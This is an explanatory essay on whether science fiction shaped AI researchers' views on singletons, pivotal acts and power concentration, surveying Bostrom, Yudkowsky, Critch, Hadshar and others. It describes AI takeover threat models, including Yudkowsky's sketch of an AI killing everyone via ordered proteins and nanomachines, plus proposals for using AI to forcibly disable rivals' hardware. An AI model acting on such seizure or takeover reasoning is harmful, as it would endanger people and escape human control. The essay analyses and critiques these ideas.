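# Fiction and AI researchers' beliefs about seizing and concentrating power

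## Background: singletons, pivotal acts and the people who discuss them

People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence read a lot of science fiction, recommend it to one another, and some write it themselves. Since the early 2000s, many of the same people have argued about whether a single actor, such as a company or a government, should use powerful AI to take decisive control of the future. The question is whether researchers' views about power come partly from the fiction they read.

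Eliezer Yudkowsky writes both fiction and AI strategy. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that was among the first to work on making very capable AI safe. Between 2010 and 2015 he serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction novel whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic. In 2015 he also wrote up the idea of a "pivotal act", roughly a single action that takes the world out of danger from AI. The standard example, which the wiki entry *Pivotal act* lists first, is to have an AI build tiny self-replicating machines that work in the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. It comes from a conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, published in 2021. According to Hsu's *Dreamers and Doomers*, Ngo, who later left OpenAI's governance team,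 published a book of 22 science fiction stories in December 2025. Both people in that conversation therefore write fiction, but this may be a coincidence, since many people in the field write stories and many of them discuss strategy.

### The terms

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and traced the idea to informal remarks he had published in 2002. The agency must be able to fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Bostrom's term is much broader than "tyranny". A world dictatorship would qualify, but so could a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code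 that everybody follows.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and that it could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other problems that many independent powers cannot solve among themselves. A bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, because there would be no neighbouring state to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He suggested that a singleton might arise if an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology used that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Most of the later strategic idea was therefore in print five years before the first chapter of HPMOR, though science fiction writers had by then been describing machines that rule the world for decades. The note cites only non-fiction, on subjects like nanotechnology and space colonisation, but this is weak evidence about whether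 fiction influenced him, because scholars rarely cite the novels that moved them.

This lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an advantage, in technology or anything else, big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The usual example is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and might have used them to dominate everyone else. The example is contested because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army, and might have survived an atomic attack too. In any case, the United States did not try, and knowing that an actor could take control does little to predict whether it would.

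Most people now use "pivotal act" to mean a single large action, taken by whoever first has powerful enough AI, that stops others from building AI that destroys the world. Melting the GPUs is an example. Yudkowsky's own definition instead covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and he called it a guarded term, meaning one that people will want to stretch and shouldn't. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post, traces his definition to 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The post's writer heard little discussion of it until 2020, and then a great deal once MIRI released its 2021 conversations. The writer suspected that most people had learned the term from context without reading the definition, and objected to its use for anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years or decades.

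The difference matters when measuring what researchers believe. On Yudkowsky's definition, an AI that only proves mathematical theorems does not perform a pivotal act, because the world stays in as much danger as before. An AI that copied human researchers into computers, where they could do decades or centuries of unhurried safety research, might well perform one, and it would not have to coerce anybody. Two people can therefore both say they favour a pivotal act while one is thinking of a very productive research institute and the other of disabling the world's computers. A critic replying to the post wanted to drop the term, partly because it "nudges people to come up with heroic actions", but did not blame novels for this.

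Power concentration means the gathering of political, economic or military control in very few hands, here through AI. No particular person coined the term. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an invented example. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 those advisers draft most of the proposals and filter most of the information that council members see, so Apex's executives have no need to seize control outright, though they could.

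Hadshar also takes outright seizure seriously. An official might have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law, or a company might build hidden loyalties into systems it sells to the army. Power could also concentrate more slowly, for example if AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and governments lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, sums up the end state as a small elite with de facto control over global political and economic decisions.

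Pivotal acts, singletons and concentrated power go together less often than casual use of the terms suggests. Someone could melt all the GPUs and leave every government in place. That would be a pivotal act without an obvious singleton, though whoever could do it could presumably do other things too. A democratic world republic would be a singleton in which power was widely shared. Apex AI gains extraordinary power without performing a pivotal act. A researcher can therefore consistently fear power concentration, expect a singleton and favour a pivotal act, and a story might influence one of those beliefs without changing the others.

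### The community and its fiction

The AI safety community is an informal group of researchers, funders, writers and forum members who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It overlaps with the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of the discussion happens publicly on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people post short stories as well as technical arguments.

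The community also overlaps with the companies that build the most capable systems, as Ngo's career shows. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is another example. In *Import AI 458*, he paired an essay on facing up to AI progress with a piece described in the newsletter's title as "a singularity story" (Clark, 2026).

People at OpenAI have worried about one person ending up in charge since almost the start of the company. In 2017 two of its founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, that the structure he wanted for the company could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats people at most tasks.) The forum post *openai email archives* reproduces more of the exchange. Musk had feared that Demis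 Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create "an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it was a bad idea to respond by creating a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

The subject came up again in April 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk that control, a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described two futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, and endorsed the second. All these statements are not reliable evidence of private belief, because founders fighting over a company have good reason to call each other would-be dictators, and a chief executive has good reason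 to say that he wants power spread widely. But they show that the vocabulary reached people with real decisions to make. It need not have come from novels. A commenter on the email archive notes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, and that both met Bostrom in 2015.

Some of the fiction comes from inside the community. HPMOR is the best-known example, and Ngo's collection is another. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, wrote the novels *Crystal Society* and *Red Heart*, the second of which is about China and AGI. He says that several people in the field credit *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risks. The community has also read novels by outsiders. Harms grew up on *Dune*, Frank Herbert's 1965 novel about a desert planet and the young man who becomes its messiah and emperor, and says he turned into "a transhumanist who spends all day thinking about superintelligence".

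Scenarios are harder to classify. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, narrates the arrival of superintelligence in dated episodes, and Hadshar's account of Apex AI does something similar in a few paragraphs. Writers usually mean their scenarios as serious guesses, or at least as illustrations of a serious guess, and Hadshar warns readers that the companies are made up and the plot very stylised. Scenarios still affect readers much as stories do. Harms has met many laypeople who read *AI 2027* to the end and would never have got through a technical paper half as long. It makes sense to count scenarios as part of the community's fiction, but they often contain explicit arguments too, so if someone changes their mind after reading one, it can be hard to tell whether the plot or the argument persuaded them.

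### What it would take to show an influence

People who argue about this fiction tend to conflate three claims: that the stories favour taking control, that AI researchers read them, and that reading them changed what researchers believe about power. The third claim, which is causal, is usually the one people care about. Showing that a novel's hero takes over the world, and that half the field has read the novel, does not show that it changed any reader's view of strategy.

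A comment under Harms's essay shows how easily the claims can be confused. The commenter recalls a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, where some of the participants looked for questions that would divide the gathering in two. The first question to split it in half was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" This is a casual memory of one self-selected gathering, but it is still decent evidence that the novel brought people in. It isn't evidence of what they thought about pivotal acts, before or after. However, a novel that brings someone into a community where others argue for pivotal acts has played some part in that person's later beliefs, even if they were persuaded entirely by essays and conversation.

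The causal claim needs a comparison with people who did not read the stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 researchers who had read HPMOR approved of pivotal acts. If 40 out of 100 non-readers also approved, there would be no sign that the book had made a difference. If only 15 did, reading might explain the 25-point gap, but so might a selection effect, in which people who already lean towards a belief choose reading that suits it. Somebody who picks up a very long novel about a boy who out-reasons the adults around him may already have been fond of bold individual plans. Harms raises the same doubt about himself, suggesting that his love of *Dune* and his transhumanism might both come from "some genetic disposition".

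The most reliable way to separate the two would be to randomly assign people to read either the book or something else, then ask both groups about power. No known experiment has done this with AI researchers, so nearly all the evidence is indirect. It comes from plots, readers' own accounts, experiments on other people with other stories, and other fields in which fiction may have influenced policy.

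People give three main accounts of how fiction relates to the strategy of taking control. Some think people learned the strategy from stories that made it feel natural for one clever person or group to take control for everyone's good. Others think people reached the strategy through argument, and that those who found such arguments appealing also liked such books. Still others read the stories as warnings against taking control, and think a reader who learned anything from them would have learned to distrust whoever tries it.

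The answers differ on more than one claim. People who say researchers learned the strategy from the stories must hold that the stories favour control, that researchers read them and that reading them changed minds. People who credit argument instead can accept that everyone read the stories, and even that the stories glorify control, and deny only that reading them made the difference. People who see the stories as warnings deny that they favour control, but can still believe that they strongly influenced readers, by turning them against it.

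## The view that stories taught researchers to think of taking control

The arguments for this view come from two largely separate groups. Some novelists in the AI safety community argue that fiction changes minds, and they mostly welcome this because they hope their own writing will do the same. Critics of the technology industry argue that its leaders picked up bad ideas about power from science fiction. Hardly anyone makes both arguments about AI safety researchers in particular, so the best version of the view draws on both groups.

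### Why novelists think fiction persuades

In a 2025 essay posted the day *Red Heart* came out, Harms gives five reasons to expect that stories often change minds more than non-fiction does. The first is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed claim more believable than a vaguer claim that includes it. For example, "a company will control the US government by 2035 through the AI advisers it supplies" can easily feel more likely than "a company will control the US government by 2035". It can't be more likely, because whenever the longer claim comes true, the shorter one does too. Harms suspects that people make this mistake because detail usually comes from someone with firsthand experience. He once told an important stranger at a party that Disney doesn't own Disney World, which he had read in a science fiction novel a few years earlier and had come to remember as a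 surprising fact.

Harms also thinks that readers argue less with a novel than with an essay, whose writer can look like an opponent. When he put Chinese communists into *Red Heart*, he could explore their views without stopping to refute them, since they were only characters. Stories also hold people's attention for longer. People can read a 300-page thriller in a weekend, but most never read that many pages of dry non-fiction in a row. People disagree about whether some current language models want power or only act as if they do, but a novelist can decide that they do and write about the consequences. Finally, he thinks that far more people respond to what feels cool, exciting or funny than to data.

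These effects worry him a little. He calls them "dual-use", with the possible exception of the lowered defences, because they help false ideas as well as true ones. The exception is odd, since a reader who stops arguing with a book also stops arguing with its mistakes. He thinks the danger is greatest when the mistake is in the background of the story and concerns something readers have little experience of, and he singles out psychology, sociology and economics. In stories, for instance, every plucky rebel fights a tyrannical empire, and every environmental disaster comes from corporate greed. He doesn't mention stories about seizing power, but they seem to be a good example, because very few readers have any experience of a coup.

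Tim Underwood, who then made his living from self-published novels, covered similar ground in *When can Fiction Change the World?*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He was planning to write novels about AI and wanted to know when earlier novels had influenced society. One of his answers is that they radicalise people who already agree. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* persuaded few slave owners, who mostly didn't read it, but it made many Northerners who already disliked slavery care far more about the issue. By analogy, a novel probably wouldn't win over a researcher who thought AI risk was silly, but it might make a worried one readier to consider something drastic. He adds that when a cause needs intense effort from a small number of people, radicalising a few of them is probably more useful than mildly persuading a majority. That would matter for pivotal acts, since a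 single company might carry one out without persuading any voters.

He also notes that people asked to recall a murder trial or a chemical explosion tend to think of one from television or films, while people asked to recall a road accident or a date tend to think of their own. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so fiction supplies most of the examples, though history books offer real coups and conquests. Underwood thought that AI researchers had some protection because in their daily experience AI was "extremely dumb". That was fair in the days of GPT-3, but it isn't any more. Knowing a lot about neural networks also doesn't help much in predicting how a government would treat a company with a decisive lead. Researchers have about as little experience of that as anyone else, so they have little to check a novel against.

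### What critics think the stories teach about power

In a 2023 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross apologised for his "part in the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power" (quoted in Werdmuller 2023, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*). He argues at more length in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* that billionaires now in their fifties are spending their fortunes on things they read about in science fiction as teenagers. Musk wants to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos prefers giant orbital habitats, and Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on the metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

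Stross thinks readers absorbed the politics of the stories along with the gadgets, unknowingly taking in elitism and a belief that technology solves social problems. He traces these politics to the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback, who from 1926 published tales that mixed dreams of getting rich with faith in technology and a taste for colonising frontiers. Gernsback's rival John W. Campbell, whom Stross describes as a racist and a red-baiter, promoted Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Stross thinks the result of this influence is a "tech plutocracy" that seems intent on imposing its agenda on eight billion people.

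He borrows the name for this agenda, TESCREAL, from Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Because the list includes rationalism and effective altruism, his complaint about billionaires also covers safety researchers. But Gebru and Torres are asking what motivates the drive to build AGI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The paper's subtitle mentions eugenics but doesn't mention novels.

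Stross adds fiction to the argument. He told his 2023 audience that the ideology comes from "an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past", as the blog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living* records. Globaia, which compiled simplified definitions from the paper, says that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. If that's right, asking researchers where their ideas came from would do little to settle whether fiction was the source.

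Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, has focused on Musk, who she thinks created a new political economy, "Muskism". She discussed it with Michigan Public (2022). In Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk is building a sci-fi world*, she describes it as a form of capitalism in which science-fiction fantasies move share prices more than earnings do. Lepore (2025) added that few public figures are "more shackled to the past".

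Her remarks on robots bear more directly on AI. The usual film begins after the robots have taken over and ends when the hero and heroine fight them off. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore says she is interested in what the film skips, which is how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Somebody who grew up on these stories has imagined the final battle many times but may never have imagined the decision to buy the robots. Hadshar's invented company Apex AI gains control by supplying a council with advisers, which is not exciting enough for such a film. So if Lepore is right, fiction might lead researchers to expect sudden seizures of power and overlook gradual ones. A pivotal act also looks like the natural answer to a sudden seizure.

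Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, studies influential "sociotechnical fictions" such as metaphors, scenarios and prototypes, rather than novels and films. He argues that people mistake these fictions for knowledge because scientists and engineers produce them, and that the fiction of AGI presents private companies and investors as the rightful stewards of humanity's technological future. His concept would fit a forecast like *AI 2027* better than it fits *Dune*. The paper is theoretical, and some of it is too sweeping, such as the claim that longtermists, who give priority to the far future, generally treat concentrated wealth and power as essential for steering civilisation. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, published Hadshar's long warning about that kind of concentration.

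Critics of HPMOR are of limited help here because they often discuss whether it is a good book. The pseudonymous su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave it one and a half stars out of five. In 2026 WSCFriedman, in *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie*, defended its structure against the charge that the main plot starts too late. A critical podcast, HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality, does make a huge causal claim. Its page for *Stand By Me* describes the series as a quest to understand the fan fiction "that created the modern world", though this is presumably half a joke.

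### From plot to expectation

None of these writers sets out in full how a novel might lead someone to favour a pivotal act. Their arguments do fit together into a chain, though:

1. A few unusually capable people see a danger that everyone else misses.
2. The institutions that ought to deal with it are too slow, stupid or corrupt to be any use.
3. Everything comes down to one decisive moment, and whoever acts then settles the future.
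4. The right people win, and they use their power kindly.
5. The reader comes to expect real events to go the same way.

The earlier steps describe a plot, but the last is a claim about readers. The worry is that readers of a fantasy novel will recognize the wizards as invented but still accept the assumption that committees always dither. This is the sort of background mistake Harms warns about, since a reader who has never sat on a national security council has no particular reason to question a novelist's portrayal of one.

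The kindness of the winners probably matters most for strategy. A singleton can be good or bad, and anyone who proposes a pivotal act has to explain why the people who can melt every GPU would stop there. A novelist answers by giving the hero a conscience, and readers know it is real because they have spent hundreds of pages inside the hero's head, but nobody has that sort of access to a chief executive. Several of the community's favourite books arguably don't end with kind winners, though.

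Yudkowsky apparently did not want HPMOR to teach anything about AI. In the LessWrong thread *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, he removed another member's mention of friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe and benevolent. He felt "fairly strongly about not mixing that into the fic", and worried that people who couldn't discuss Harry Potter without bringing up AI might have a problem. This is evidence against the idea that he wrote the book as propaganda for pivotal acts, but weaker evidence against the book having had any influence. As a commenter under Harms's essay points out, fiction often persuades best when it isn't openly meant to persuade, and the steps above don't require a story to mention AI.

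### Ender's Game and Evil Genius

The most concrete example of a novel connected to a real plan for AI comes from outside the rationalist circle. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, read Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* partway through a neuroscience PhD. The novel is about a boy genius who goes to a space station, undergoes extreme tests and has to take responsibility for humanity's survival. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis felt that someone had finally written a book about him.

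In Mallaby's account, quoted in an online *Book review* of the biography, Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" gave the best chance of safe AI, and imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build superintelligence together. (Mallaby uses the word for a single project, which is narrower than Bostrom's world order with one decision-maker, though such a project might lead to one.) Mallaby calls the plan a mash-up of Ender's secret space station and the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico, and says it came up in conversation from time to time.

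The novel has capable people, a hidden base and the fate of humanity at stake, and Hassabis, unlike most readers of science fiction, could act on the idea. But the order of events counts against the view that the novel gave it to him. Mallaby told an audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, and Hassabis had founded a company before he began the PhD. Feeling that the book was about him also meant recognising something in it, which suggests that he already had part of the idea.

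The other half of the mash-up, the Manhattan Project, was real. Hassabis told Mallaby with pleasure that DeepMind was the new Manhattan Project, and that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing outside DeepMind's first office. He would therefore have had a model for a secluded team of scientists even without Card's novel. He also didn't follow Ender's example very closely. In 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google and gave up a good deal of control, which the *Book review* interprets as choosing to be a scientist rather than Ender.

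Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis had earlier founded Elixir Studios, which made the 2004 video game *Evil Genius*, in which the player is a supervillain who builds a secret base and tries to dominate the world. According to the passage from Mallaby in the same review, Musk was still bitter a year after his bid failed and denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, "the evidence being" that he had once worked on the game. Designing a villain is almost no evidence of being one, so if Musk meant this, it is a clear case of fictional evidence, which means treating events in invented stories as if they showed how the real world behaves.

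Other sources support part of the report. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* confirms that Hassabis's studio made the game. Musk's suspicion was also real. According to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Brockman testified at the 2026 trial over OpenAI that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. Brockman said the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

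How seriously Musk took the game is less clear. Another *Book Review* of the biography says he "joked" about Hassabis's evil genius credentials, while the book's official page, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, says he has at times regarded Hassabis as an evil genius. The phrase "the evidence being" could also be Mallaby's own dry comment on Musk's reasoning.

Musk had much better evidence than the game. DeepMind had invited him to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, where he heard its plans. In a February 2016 email that PC Gamer reproduces, he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", an unkind but recognisable description of the single project that Hassabis wanted. The emails in that article don't mention the game. Musk had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and had since helped to start a competitor. So the game probably gave him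 a memorable way to express a suspicion he already had for other reasons.

At most, *Evil Genius* made Musk see a rival as someone who would take control, rather than teaching Musk to want it himself. That could still lead people to seek control, because anyone who believes a villain is about to win has a reason to take control first. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google* reports the account of Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI some years after it was founded. He says its founders wanted a "countervailing force" to avoid concentrating so much power in Hassabis's hands, and the result was a second company racing to build AGI.

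### Influence or resemblance

Stross's evidence is mostly the resemblance between old stories and what some billionaires want, such as colonies in space. He has stronger evidence for a few of his examples. In an interview with the Atlantic, Peter Thiel compared the immortality he hopes for to that of Tolkien's elves, which at least shows that he had the books in mind. Musk lands his rockets on barges whose names come from Iain M. Banks's novels about a galactic socialist utopia. He clearly enjoyed the novels, but they clearly did not make him a socialist, so a reader can love a story without adopting its politics.

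Stross also says that science fiction passed elitism and a colonial outlook on to its readers, and that the billionaires mistook cautionary tales for a road map. These claims are in tension, though they could be true of different books. If a reader takes a warning for a plan, he didn't learn the plan from the author, and the book at most gave him a vivid picture of what he already wanted.

Lepore's argument about Musk has the same difficulty, because she thinks he misreads the messages of famous novels. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Why Muskism is not just post-Fordist, it is post-humanist*, Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff suggest in *Muskism* that this may not matter, because Musk cares more about the form of science fiction than its content. On that account, someone could take up the idea of a founder who builds a new order inside the old one and ignore what the novelist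 thought of it. This defends the claim that fiction influenced Musk but makes it very hard to test, because the claim no longer depends much on the novels' content.

None of these critics compares the beliefs of people who read the stories with those of people who didn't, and they mostly discuss billionaires. The novelists are closer to the AI safety community and more careful about causes. Harms concedes that *Dune* may not have made him a transhumanist. He has the same doubt about his favourite political example, Ronald Reagan's plan for shooting down missiles, which resembled a weapon in a 1940 film Reagan had starred in. Reagan may have liked the plan on its merits. Harms also expects that for every person who chose a career because of a story, several others chose theirs for more ordinary reasons.

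Many people feared that the television series *24*, which showed torture working, would make viewers approve of torture. Underwood thinks its net effect was most likely zero, because the idea of using torture was already common. He remembers it occurring to him as a teenager on the morning of 11 September 2001. Stopping everyone else from building a terrible weapon may be just as obvious an idea to anyone who believes the weapon is coming. If so, a researcher could think of pivotal acts without reading about them in a novel, and finding the same idea in a novel would be weak evidence that the researcher got it there.

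A commenter under Harms's essay thinks that people underrate fiction's influence because it is embarrassing to admit to, and that serious people like to say scientific papers changed their minds. This seems plausible, and it would mean that researchers' own accounts leave out some of fiction's influence, though it doesn't show how much. Another reader wrote under the same essay that Harms's *Crystal* trilogy was a major reason they became concerned about AI safety. They learned a few important concepts from the novels, chiefly the difference between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, and this led them directly to Bostrom's work. Anyone who takes that route will find the decisive strategic advantage and the singleton presented as arguments in Bostrom's work, regardless of how the novels treat power.

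## The view that the ideas came from argument and readers selected themselves

On another account of the community's beliefs, people took the idea of a decisive move seriously because non-fiction writers gave them reasons to, and the people who liked those reasons also tended to like novels about clever people saving the world. On this account, what matters is how someone judges Bostrom's arguments, even if a novel led them to him. Either half of the account could be true without the other. The arguments might explain the beliefs even if nobody in the field liked fiction, and the same people might be drawn to both the arguments and the novels even if the arguments are bad.

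### From Good's machine to Bostrom's singleton

The argument starts with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

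Yudkowsky, who quotes Good at the start of his technical paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that an intelligence explosion depends on how fast a mind's abilities grow when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine's first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each gain is instead a fifth larger than the one before, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the machine improves faster and faster until it reaches some physical limit. Good's reasoning doesn't establish which of these to expect.

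This reasoning doesn't depend on fiction, so readers can check it without having read any. But Good thought novelists had made the point first. He found it curious that people so seldom made it outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Bostrom extended the argument to who would hold power. In *Superintelligence*, the outcome depends largely on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one and how long the intelligence explosion takes. A six-month lead means little if the climb from human ability to vast superiority takes ten years, because rivals can spy, copy or catch up. If the climb takes three weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has started, and has a decisive strategic advantage that it could use to form a singleton. The argument depends on a forecast of the climb's speed, which people still dispute, and not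 on a fictional plot.

In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group on that chapter. One of the highest-rated comments came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*. So at least one of the community's best-known storytellers had been discussing arguments about decisive leads for a decade before he put such a lead in a scenario.

Bostrom had argued for forcible action much earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a large range of objects atom by atom. In this scenario, dangerous self-replicating machines are much easier to build than defences against them. Designs for the machines may already be online, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Sooner or later a hate group or a lone psychopath would destroy the biosphere. Bostrom concludes that responsible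 countries must stop assemblers from spreading until defences exist, by persuasion if possible and by force if not.

This contains most of the idea of a pivotal act, and it was published eight years before the first chapter of HPMOR. The main difference is that Bostrom has in mind a powerful state or a coalition rather than a laboratory acting alone. It would try diplomacy first, use no more force than it needed and perhaps compensate the people of the country it attacked.

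His premises here do rest on an invented scene. The conclusion follows because he has assumed that attack is easy, defence is hard and rivals are close. A reader who accepts the inference learns what to do in that world, but not whether it resembles the real one. Philosophers often use hypothetical cases like this, which are legitimate as long as somebody checks the assumptions.

Fiction also appears elsewhere in the paper. Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known example of a world government that makes itself permanent and stops all progress, and his references include *Dr. Strangelove*. He describes his appendix, which argues that only a singleton may be able to prevent a bleak evolutionary future, as "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". But he has separate reasons for thinking that a world government could last, chiefly surveillance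 and mind control. His 2005 note repeats that a singleton might be perpetually stable and gives the same reasons, without mentioning Huxley. The premise therefore doesn't depend on the novel, but since no government has ever been permanent, it might seem less plausible to people who had never read about a permanent one in fiction.

People had already reasoned this way about a real weapon. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, under threat of war if necessary. The official American proposal, the Baruch plan of 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws heavily on Bostrom, imagines a digital version, in which a country with superintelligence persuades the others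 to give up their own AI. Russell's case is decent evidence that people can arrive at this strategy without any novels about AI. He knew of a terrible weapon that was about to spread and a short period in which only one side had it, and that was apparently enough. (H. G. Wells had been writing novels about world government for decades by then, so Russell's generation had its own fiction on the subject.)

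### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Its first seven points build up to the pivotal act:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. DeepMind's AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself.
2. A capable enough system could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure.
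3. The first attempt at operating such a system has to work, because a failure leaves nobody to try again.
4. Humanity can't just decide not to build it. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too.
5. Building something weak and safe doesn't help, because somebody else will build something stronger.
6. Whoever gets there first must therefore use AI for one very large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.
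7. No AI that is too weak to be dangerous could carry out that task.

The claim about overwhelming power depends most heavily on a story. Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds machines the size of bacteria, and these spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He means this as a lower bound, since a real superintelligence might think of something better, and he relies on engineering studies of nanotechnology as well as on the scene. He also notes that, before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. But each stage of the plan succeeds because Yudkowsky writes it that way, and in a real attempt the proteins might not assemble into anything.

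Facebook AI Research is something like a villain in the claim about rivals, where it repeatedly appears as the lab that destroys the world six months after somebody else has failed to stop it. The lab was real, and Yudkowsky complained that its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety, but the six months is a guess. The point about weak systems doesn't need a story. As Yudkowsky says, a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

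His example of a large enough task is "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't think anyone should really use a powerful AI to do this, because the tiny machines doing the burning would have to hunt for chips all over a complicated world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He thinks every known pivotal act is too extreme for respectable discussion, so he chose one he could disown when people were shocked. He could reply "I don't actually advocate doing that" and explain that it was a slight overestimate of the power required.

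Yudkowsky's disclaimer rejects only the specific example of shutting down every GPU in the world. He still thinks that somebody has to do something nearly as drastic. He uses the example mostly to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether they would work on a system powerful enough to carry it out, and he thinks that many clever proposals immediately fail. His argument would still hold if he replaced the example with any other task of the same difficulty.

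### Critch's objections and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, had argued against the idea two months earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Dozens of people had told him, in short, that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of those projects will eventually build it unsafely. They concluded that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Some were half joking when they said that a lab should "melt all the chip fabs", but when he pressed them, at least a dozen turned out to be serious.

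Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the group doesn't have to do the job itself. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have other startling systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A lab with that plan, he argues, has to hire people who will tolerate an openly hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Its staff will find it hard to work with other organisations, and will start to distrust one another as the team grows. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Other labs will hear about the plan from people who leave, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder. Critch thinks humanity should have hardware-destroying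 weapons for emergencies, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

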